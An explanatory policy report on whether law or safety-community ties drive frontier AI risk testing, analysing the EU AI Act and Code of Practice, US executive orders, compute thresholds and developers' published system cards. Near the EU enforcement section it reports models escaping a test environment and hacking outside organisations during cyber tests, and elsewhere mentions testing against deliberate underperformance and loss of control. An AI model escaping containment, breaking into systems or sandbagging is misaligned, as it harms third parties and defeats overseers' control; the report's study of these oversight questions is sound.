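# How far legal exposure explains AI developers' testing for severe risks

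## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

Companies that build highly capable AI models test some of them for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. They check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems, or act outside its operators' control. This work is called frontier risk testing, whether it happens before or after a model's release. Developers differ widely in how much of it they do, or at least in how much they disclose.

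In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released two models with a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) that ran to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares nine developers and lists the tests of each one's leading model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a long entry on biological and chemical weapons, with methods and a stated conclusion. Elon Musk's company xAI has a shorter one. For DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and for Mistral in France, the entry reads "Not Mentioned".

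Law could explain the difference, because the European Union, California and China all have rules on advanced AI that cover different firms and require different things. Social connection could also explain it, since several of the developers that publish most have close links with the researchers and non-profits who work on catastrophic harm from AI. The answer matters for policy because extending the law to more firms should spread testing if law drives it. If social links drive it instead, the same law may produce little more than paperwork from firms that lack them.

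### What counts as testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough one, which tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work. A model may do well on written questions about viruses and still be of little use at the bench. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 had the internet only. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks,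 compared with five in the other group. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but across all participants no difference on any single task was statistically significant. Models have improved a good deal since, so the finding is now more dated than the method.

Wet-lab trials are rare. Computer-based tests are easier to run, and they can suggest the opposite conclusion. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone.

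Saying that a developer "tests" can mean that it ran tests, that it published them, that the tests were good, or that the results changed a release. People arguing about the effect of law often don't distinguish between these meanings.

Developers can test their models without publishing the tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model came out in July 2025 with no system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and is a director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results. According to the blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but did not publish the results. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese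 regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without disclosing its scope or results. None of these three accounts includes evidence that an outsider could check. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its reliance on public documents makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. "Not Mentioned" is therefore good evidence about whether a developer published tests, but weak evidence about whether it ran them.

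A test's quality depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, as *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* recounts. The model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's tests were not good evidence of that. Even careful testers accept some understatement of a model's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, limits how much text a model may process on each of AISI's shorter cyber tasks so that results stay comparable over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit makes models look weaker than they are.

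It is harder to observe whether test results change a release, but there are cases on both sides. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). By contrast, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 after it scored 71.9% on a test of dishonesty, above the 50% ceiling in the company's own policy, as the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI argued that a coding model with weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 posed little risk.

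A law could change one of these outcomes without changing the others. For instance, a duty to publish could lead developers to write longer system cards without running any more tests.

### Legal exposure

Legal exposure is the degree to which the law requires a developer to test or report. It has several parts, and a firm can rank high on one and low on another.

A developer's legal exposure depends first on where a rule applies, since it may bind firms established in a place or any firm that offers a model there. It also depends on which models the rule covers, commonly decided by a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Finally, it depends on what the rule requires. A rule may demand particular tests, only a summary of whatever tests the developer chose to run, or tests for something other than severe risks. Chinese developers, for example,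 face security assessments before launch, but the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule there that explicitly addresses frontier risks. A Chinese firm may thus be heavily regulated and still have very little legal exposure related to severe risks.

The remaining parts are the chance of enforcement and the size of the penalty. *AI Model Registries* (2024) observes that a fixed fine is hard to set when developers range from small academic teams to very rich companies, and suggests a share of annual turnover instead. A regulator may also be able to suspend a service, which threatens the firm's whole income in that market.

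Economists combine these last parts in a simple model of deterrence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out for data protection in India, and it carries over directly. A firm complies when

k < p × (F + L)

where k is the cost of complying, F the penalty, L the loss of reputation that comes with being caught, and p the probability that a breach occurs and that the regulator detects and punishes it. In the worked example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the penalty is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss 1 billion and the probability 15%. Defection then has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of compliance, and the firm complies. With the other figures fixed, it would do so at any probability above roughly 2.9%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why enforcement can matter more than the size of the maximum fine. Where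 penalties are already large, the regulator's capacity to find breaches decides the outcome.

The model has several gaps when applied to frontier risk testing. It assumes that a developer either complies or doesn't, but a developer can satisfy a loosely worded duty with poor tests. It also assumes that p is known, but a firm facing a new law has no enforcement record from which to estimate it. The cost k includes more than the price of the tests, because testing can delay a launch while rivals go ahead, and a bad result may oblige the firm to spend money on safeguards or hold the AI model back.

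People also obey rules for reasons other than fear of penalties. The experimental study *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) opens with several theories of why people obey: the deterrence account, which the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968; Tom Tyler's argument that people obey chiefly because they regard the authority as legitimate; and accounts based on social norms. A developer might follow a European rule because its engineers think the rule is sensible, or because other developers follow it.

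Most importantly, a firm may gain from testing even where no law requires it. If that gain is V, the condition becomes k < p × (F + L) + V. V can include avoiding a disaster, gaining customers' confidence and acting on the convictions of staff. The gain from publication can be negative. Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, who says that risk reports help American firms raise money, while Chinese firms avoid publicising risks because it is harder to win over regulators and investors with a model that looks risky.

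### Community ties

The safety community consists of the researchers, funders, non-profits and company staff organised around preventing catastrophic harm from AI. A developer's community ties are its links to that community through founders, staff, funders, advisers and outside testers. Strong ties could raise V by bringing in people who want the tests done, and lower k by bringing in people who know how to do them.

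Counting links is not enough to measure this. The Center for AI Safety had links to both Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) credits it with a contribution to a virology test, and one of its directors was advising xAI when Grok 4 came out without a card. An adviser has less influence than a founder or a large internal team. It is also uncertain whether links lead to testing or testing leads to links. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing depends on companies' willingness to give evaluators access before release. A developer that already wants to test will therefore acquire links in the process. Founders and early staff are a better measure because they were in place before the tests.

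### Three hypotheses

Legal exposure or ties may drive firms' testing, or both apparent effects may reflect something else, such as how capable a firm's models are or what its customers expect. The predictions of these hypotheses differ most clearly for two types of firm.

| Hypothesis | High exposure, weak ties | Low exposure, strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| Law drives testing | Tests and reports about as much as the law demands, starting near the date it takes effect | Tests little until a law reaches it |
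| Ties drive testing | Does the formal minimum or less, with tests of poor quality | Tests a great deal, including dangers no law mentions |
| Something else drives both | Tests if its models are near the frontier or its customers ask | The same: tests only if capability or commerce gives a reason |

Mistral seems to fit the middle column, because it is European and the Future of Life Institute describes it as the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine firms. Its silence would count against the law hypothesis, but only if its model crosses the European threshold and the firm had reason to expect enforcement at the time. Past cases fit the right-hand column better than present ones. By July 2025, when Nolan called system cards an industry standard, leading American developers were already publishing them under voluntary pledges, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, was still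 more than five months from taking effect. That is hard to explain by law alone. But it doesn't show that ties explain it, because those developers also had the most capable models and the most public attention.

Capability is a serious rival explanation for the Chinese cases. CAISI, the US government body that tests models by agreement with developers, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. A developer that far behind could reason that its model adds little danger when stronger ones already exist. The lag weakens the case for testing but doesn't remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include systems up to a year behind the best, so a model eight months behind still qualifies.

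The hypotheses can also be true together. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes company safety policies as a product of Western industry practice that Western regulation has since codified. If people with community ties shaped that practice, then those ties indirectly influence a firm that tests because of the law.

### What a dozen firms can show

About a dozen firms matter here, too few to estimate how much of the difference in testing is due to law and how much to ties. Sorting twelve firms by high or low exposure and strong or weak ties leaves an average of three per group, and adding high or low capability leaves one or two. Some groups will be empty, because firms with strong ties also tend to be highly capable and based in the United States.

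In the virus trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups, which therefore differed only by chance in everything except access to AI. Even so, few people finished the core tasks, and the result was compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. AI developers were not randomly assigned to the laws they face, since firms choose where to set up and sell, and they lobby over the rules. There may not even be a distinct share of testing that legal exposure explains. If a good test requires both a legal push and staff who know how to run it, removing either one eliminates the test, so each cause accounts for all of it.

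Comparing firms under the same law can still be informative. If their testing differs, the text of the law cannot be the reason, though differences in which firms meet its thresholds, or in how heavily a penalty would weigh on each, still might be. For example, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all subject to Chinese national rules, but of the three, only Z.ai returned the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. That is a difference in openness and may not reflect a difference in testing.

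The other comparison is within one firm as the laws around it change, which holds founders and culture roughly constant. Its weakness is timing, because firms act ahead of deadlines, and other pressures arrive in the same months. For example, after the criticism of July 2025, including from a researcher at Anthropic who called the missing report "reckless", xAI issued its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, with a section on dangerous dual-use capabilities. California's SB 53 cannot have compelled that card, because it took effect on 1 January 2026. The company may have been responding to the criticism or to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, or it may have been drafting the card all along. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports on weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation under the company's own written framework.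 SB 53 was in force by then, but it can explain at most the difference between the two cards.

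## What European Union law requires of the largest models

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties depend on what an AI system is for, so a tool that screens job applicants carries heavier duties than a spam filter. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. These are the rules that bear on frontier risk testing. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce some paperwork, and providers of the most capable models must also test them.

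### Which firms and models the Act covers

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or for free. The provider's home country does not matter. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. DeepSeek and Alibaba can therefore be providers even when they give away a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A firm that builds its model into its own chatbot but sells no access to the model itself is normally a provider too. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

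Legal exposure under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) depends largely on whether a model counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A model counts if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes them for any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, considering factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

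The people who drafted the safety part of the Code of Practice wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They added that the threshold may have been suitable when only a handful of models crossed it, but might soon no longer be.

### Which Chinese and European models fall below the threshold

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it when they know a model's size and the amount of its training data. The usual approximation is

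C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (weights) that are active as the model processes each piece of text, and D the number of pieces, or tokens, in the training data. Many recent models activate only a small part of their weights at a time, which keeps C low even when the whole model is very large. Applied to figures that the developers have published, the formula gives these estimates:

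| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (China, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (China, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

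All four models fall below 10^25, the three Chinese ones by a factor of two or more. The testing duties in Article 55 therefore do not apply to them unless the Commission designates them. The formula leaves out some later stages of training, but those would have had to be very large to change the result.

Mistral's position is less clear. Its Large 2 model of July 2024 has 123 billion parameters, all of them active, and would have crossed the threshold after about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Mistral has not published how many it used. Meta used about 15 trillion for a model released the same month, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that training Large 2 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so it probably crossed. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has only 41 billion active parameters and would have needed almost 41 trillion tokens to cross, more than any model in the table used,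 so it may well fall below the threshold.

Compute estimates for one generation of models don't carry over to the next. A successor to DeepSeek-V3 with twice the active parameters and twice the data would use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, would exceed it if the model has more than about 46 billion active parameters. Alibaba has not disclosed how many it has.

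European law did not require dangerous-capability evaluations of Chinese models below the threshold, so if legal exposure explains testing, we would expect no published tests of these models. We would expect the same if developers' weak community ties were the reason, so the ratings of these models cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires the provider of every general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. It does not require testing for severe risks.

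The open-source exemption lifts the first two of these duties, along with the need for an EU representative, from providers that release a model under a free licence and publish its weights. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exemption of its own. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed the same reading. A provider of an open model above the threshold must therefore meet the same requirements as a provider of a closed one. A practical reason for this is that a developer cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards.

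For models with systemic risk, the European Union's *Article 55* (2024) adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm or evade its safeguards
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development
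- track and document serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify which dangers to test for or what result counts as a pass. A developer could argue that running a few inexpensive sets of test questions satisfies it. Most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice.

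### What the Code of Practice asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters, of which only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence of steps that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market.

A signatory first writes a safety framework explaining how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

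It then identifies the risks. Each signatory must search for systemic risks of its own model, drawing on a long list that runs from major accidents to threats to democratic processes. Whatever it finds, it must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
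- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Manipulation, the last of these, may help to trace the Code's influence, because a developer worried only about weapons and runaway AI would have less reason to test for it. xAI, which signed only this chapter, covers manipulation in its Grok 4.20 card of April 2026. This suggests that the Code had some influence, though xAI could have added the topic for its own reasons.

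For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluates the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The chapter requires testers to elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the misusers in the scenarios could, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must have enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. These standards address the weak elicitation that undermined Meta's cyber tests.

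Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. A signatory can go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. Qualified evaluators often belong to the safety community, so a firm with no ties to it may form some by complying with the Code. This makes the influence of law harder to separate from that of community ties.

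A signatory to the Code does not have to arrange outside testing before release or give free access afterwards if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this exception, the signatory must know the reference model in detail, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other sign of greater risk. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the chapter was published. Developers behind the frontier may therefore be able to test less and still follow the Code. This is one way in which the capability of a firm's models, more than its legal exposure or ties, can affect how much it tests.

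The signatory then decides whether to go ahead. Its framework must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory adds a safety margin for possible errors in its tests, and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. But each signatory defines the tiers and what counts as acceptable. Two signatories with identical test results could reach opposite decisions and both defend them under the Code, so the convictions of a firm's staff still matter.

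The final step before release is to send a report to the AI Office. The report must justify the decision to proceed, give all evaluation results needed to understand the risks, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. A signatory generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

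Signatories have to publish very little of this. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A developer could therefore send the AI Office a long report on biological weapons and still receive a "Not Mentioned" from the Future of Life Institute.

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

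### What signing changes

Signing the Code changes how a firm shows that it complies with the Act, but not what the Act requires. The European Commission says in its guidance on signing that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. It also says that the AI Office will not necessarily treat a signatory that needs time to implement every measure as having broken its commitments. A firm that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for those chapters, and any signatory may withdraw at any time. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

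Article 55, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a developer that doesn't sign the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects the developer to report its measures and explain why they suffice, for example by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. The developer may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Refusing to sign therefore doesn't remove the legal duty and probably makes it harder to meet. A non-signatory that tests less than signatories do is either relying on lax enforcement or reading Article 55 as less demanding than the Code.

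### Fines and the first enforcement

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This group includes Mistral Large 2, and also Grok 4 if xAI was offering it in the EU before the duties began. During the first year, a developer that ignored Article 55 risked no immediate fine, though it might have expected enforcement later.

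Until its powers began, the Commission relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, which did not simply follow their community ties. The privacy association IAPP reported during this period that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to grant EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access if needed once the powers started.

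Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for firms with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum fine is therefore €3 billion for a firm with a turnover of €100 billion, and €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's turnover, for a firm with €20 million. If compliance costs each firm €3 million a year, and each expects the maximum fine and ignores its reputation, the deterrence model predicts that the large firm will comply if the probability of punishment exceeds 0.1%, and the small one only if it exceeds 20%. Actual fines should be lower than the maximum, since the Commission must take account of the gravity and duration of a breach.

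Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order safeguards, or have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Refusing to supply information is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The chance of detection depends on staffing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. If there are 5 to 15 providers, as the drafters expected, that is about two to seven people per provider, and a single developer's system card can run to hundreds of pages. But the AI Office can get outside help. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, it has opened tools for whistleblowers and complaints and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

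Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It had separately asked more than 30 firms about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen did not name them. She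 explained that some developers received no safety request because they were already in close contact with the Commission, so one could infer little about a firm's record from its absence from the list.

The first serious cases arose from testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Commission officials said, in a report carried by Euronext, that both companies had told them before the incidents became public. The officials were in a better position to know, although their statement doesn't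 establish whether the firms met the Code's five-day deadline. Both firms reported only days or weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine them.

The Commission's tone then hardened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October it demanded that both companies explain how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the firms had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices, according to the November issue of *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (The Next Web, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations,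 which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it had fined neither company under these rules.

The Act's coverage of the incidents is disputed. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned the Commission's authority on this ground. However, Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and The Next Web's account suggests that the Commission may treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment. The exclusion would also be harder to invoke for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped.

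The outcome could affect how much developers test. A firm that ran no realistic cyber tests could not have had an accident of this kind. If the Commission penalises escapes but rarely checks whether other firms test at all, the developers that test most will carry the greatest legal risk. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners for stricter enforcement ask the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about their training compute and evaluation results. Without such checks, a developer can keep its legal exposure low by understating its compute or running easy tests.

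## What United States federal and state rules require

No US federal law requires developers to test their most capable models for severe risks, as Article 55 does in Europe. Federal policy has relied on a reporting order that lasted less than fifteen months, voluntary testing agreements with developers, and a review framework that the White House has kept secret. California's SB 53 goes further, but it mainly requires developers to disclose how they test and to follow their own published policies. Even so, most published frontier risk testing comes from American firms.

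### The 2023 order and the models it reached

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold that the EU later adopted. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, which covered subjects including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

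The order did not require anyone to run such tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, developers had to report the results of any relevant tests they had conducted. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

The order also covered few models. By public estimates, the best-known releases of 2024 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Firms planning a model above that threshold also had to report, so the biggest developers did have some duty. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

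### What developers published before and after the repeal

If developers had been testing because of the order, they should have published less after its repeal. The table lists the main published results and policies on severe risks from the year before the repeal and the year after.

| Developer | January 2024 to January 2025 | January 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trial of AI help with biological threats; system cards for GPT-4o and o1 | System cards for GPT-4.5, o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5; none for GPT-4.1 |
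| Anthropic | Model card for Claude 3, with additions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | System cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Paper on dangerous-capability evaluations; results for Gemini 1.5; first safety framework | Card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks after launch; safety report for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta | Tests of Llama 3.1 for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons | First safety framework; no published results for Llama 4 |
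| xAI | No dangerous-capability results | Draft safety framework; card for Grok 4, six weeks after launch |

The order required reports to the government but never required publication, so its repeal ended no requirement to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI published more after the repeal than before it, and xAI began to publish. Google's late card, Meta's silence about Llama 4 and OpenAI's decision to issue no card for GPT-4.1 all date from March and April 2025, soon after the repeal, so one could read them as its effect. However, the order would not have covered Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. OpenAI said it issued no card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model.

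Continued testing therefore shows that the largest American developers did not need this duty to keep testing. It is much weaker evidence about law in general, because the repeal removed little legal exposure. Developers also had other reasons to keep their testing teams. The EU's testing duties were due to begin in August 2025, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI issued theirs that month, weeks after the only federal reporting duty was repealed, so the pledge explains the timing better than any American law does.

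### Federal testing by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The agreements continued after the order ended. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and on 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, officials had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five firms with agreements.

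The agreements provide for government tests in addition to a developer's own. No statute obliges a firm to sign, so they do not count as legal exposure in the strict sense. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, so the prospect of a legal requirement may still have encouraged firms to sign.

Community ties are not an obvious explanation either. xAI signed although it had published much less than Anthropic or OpenAI, and wanting good relations with the government would be reason enough to sign. CAISI is also not simply part of the safety community. According to Axios, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly forced out as CAISI's director after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

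### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It then gives several agencies, including the National Security Agency and NIST, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

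Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Accounts differ on which release counts. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes it as release to the public. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), interprets it as release to other trusted partners, who would normally get the model before the public. BGR adds that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had sought 14. The 30-day maximum is close to the 20 business days that the European Code of Practice suggests as a minimum for outside testers.

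The order focuses on cyber abilities. It directs agencies to develop benchmarks for these abilities and to set up a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. A developer could cooperate fully and still have no federal reason to test whether its model helps with biological weapons.

An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline of 1 August. The report, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, mentions a meeting with industry planned for the next day but gives no details of the framework's contents. The White House would not say who had read it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Large companies had seen a preview, but developers of open models mostly had not, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework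 is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, but it was still secret in mid-October and appears to have remained so in early December 2026.

Read literally, the framework is voluntary, but observers disagree about whether it is voluntary in practice. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, which is what a licensing authority does. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had already asked in July, before the framework was finished, whether it was truly voluntary.

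The argument for the second reading is that the government has power over developers outside the order. Federal agencies buy AI services and control exports of the chips that developers depend on, so a firm might hesitate to refuse a review even if refusal carries no penalty. Conner leaves open whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, "voluntary" would be a poor description of it, and developers could come into conflict with the European AI Office, which can demand access to models.

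The secrecy makes the framework hard to use as evidence. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, what the tests are or what happens to a firm that declines, so they cannot estimate how much it adds to legal exposure. Any change in developers' cyber testing since August 2026 might be a response to the framework or to the accidents that summer in which models broke out of their test environments.

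Those accidents also lie behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
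- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

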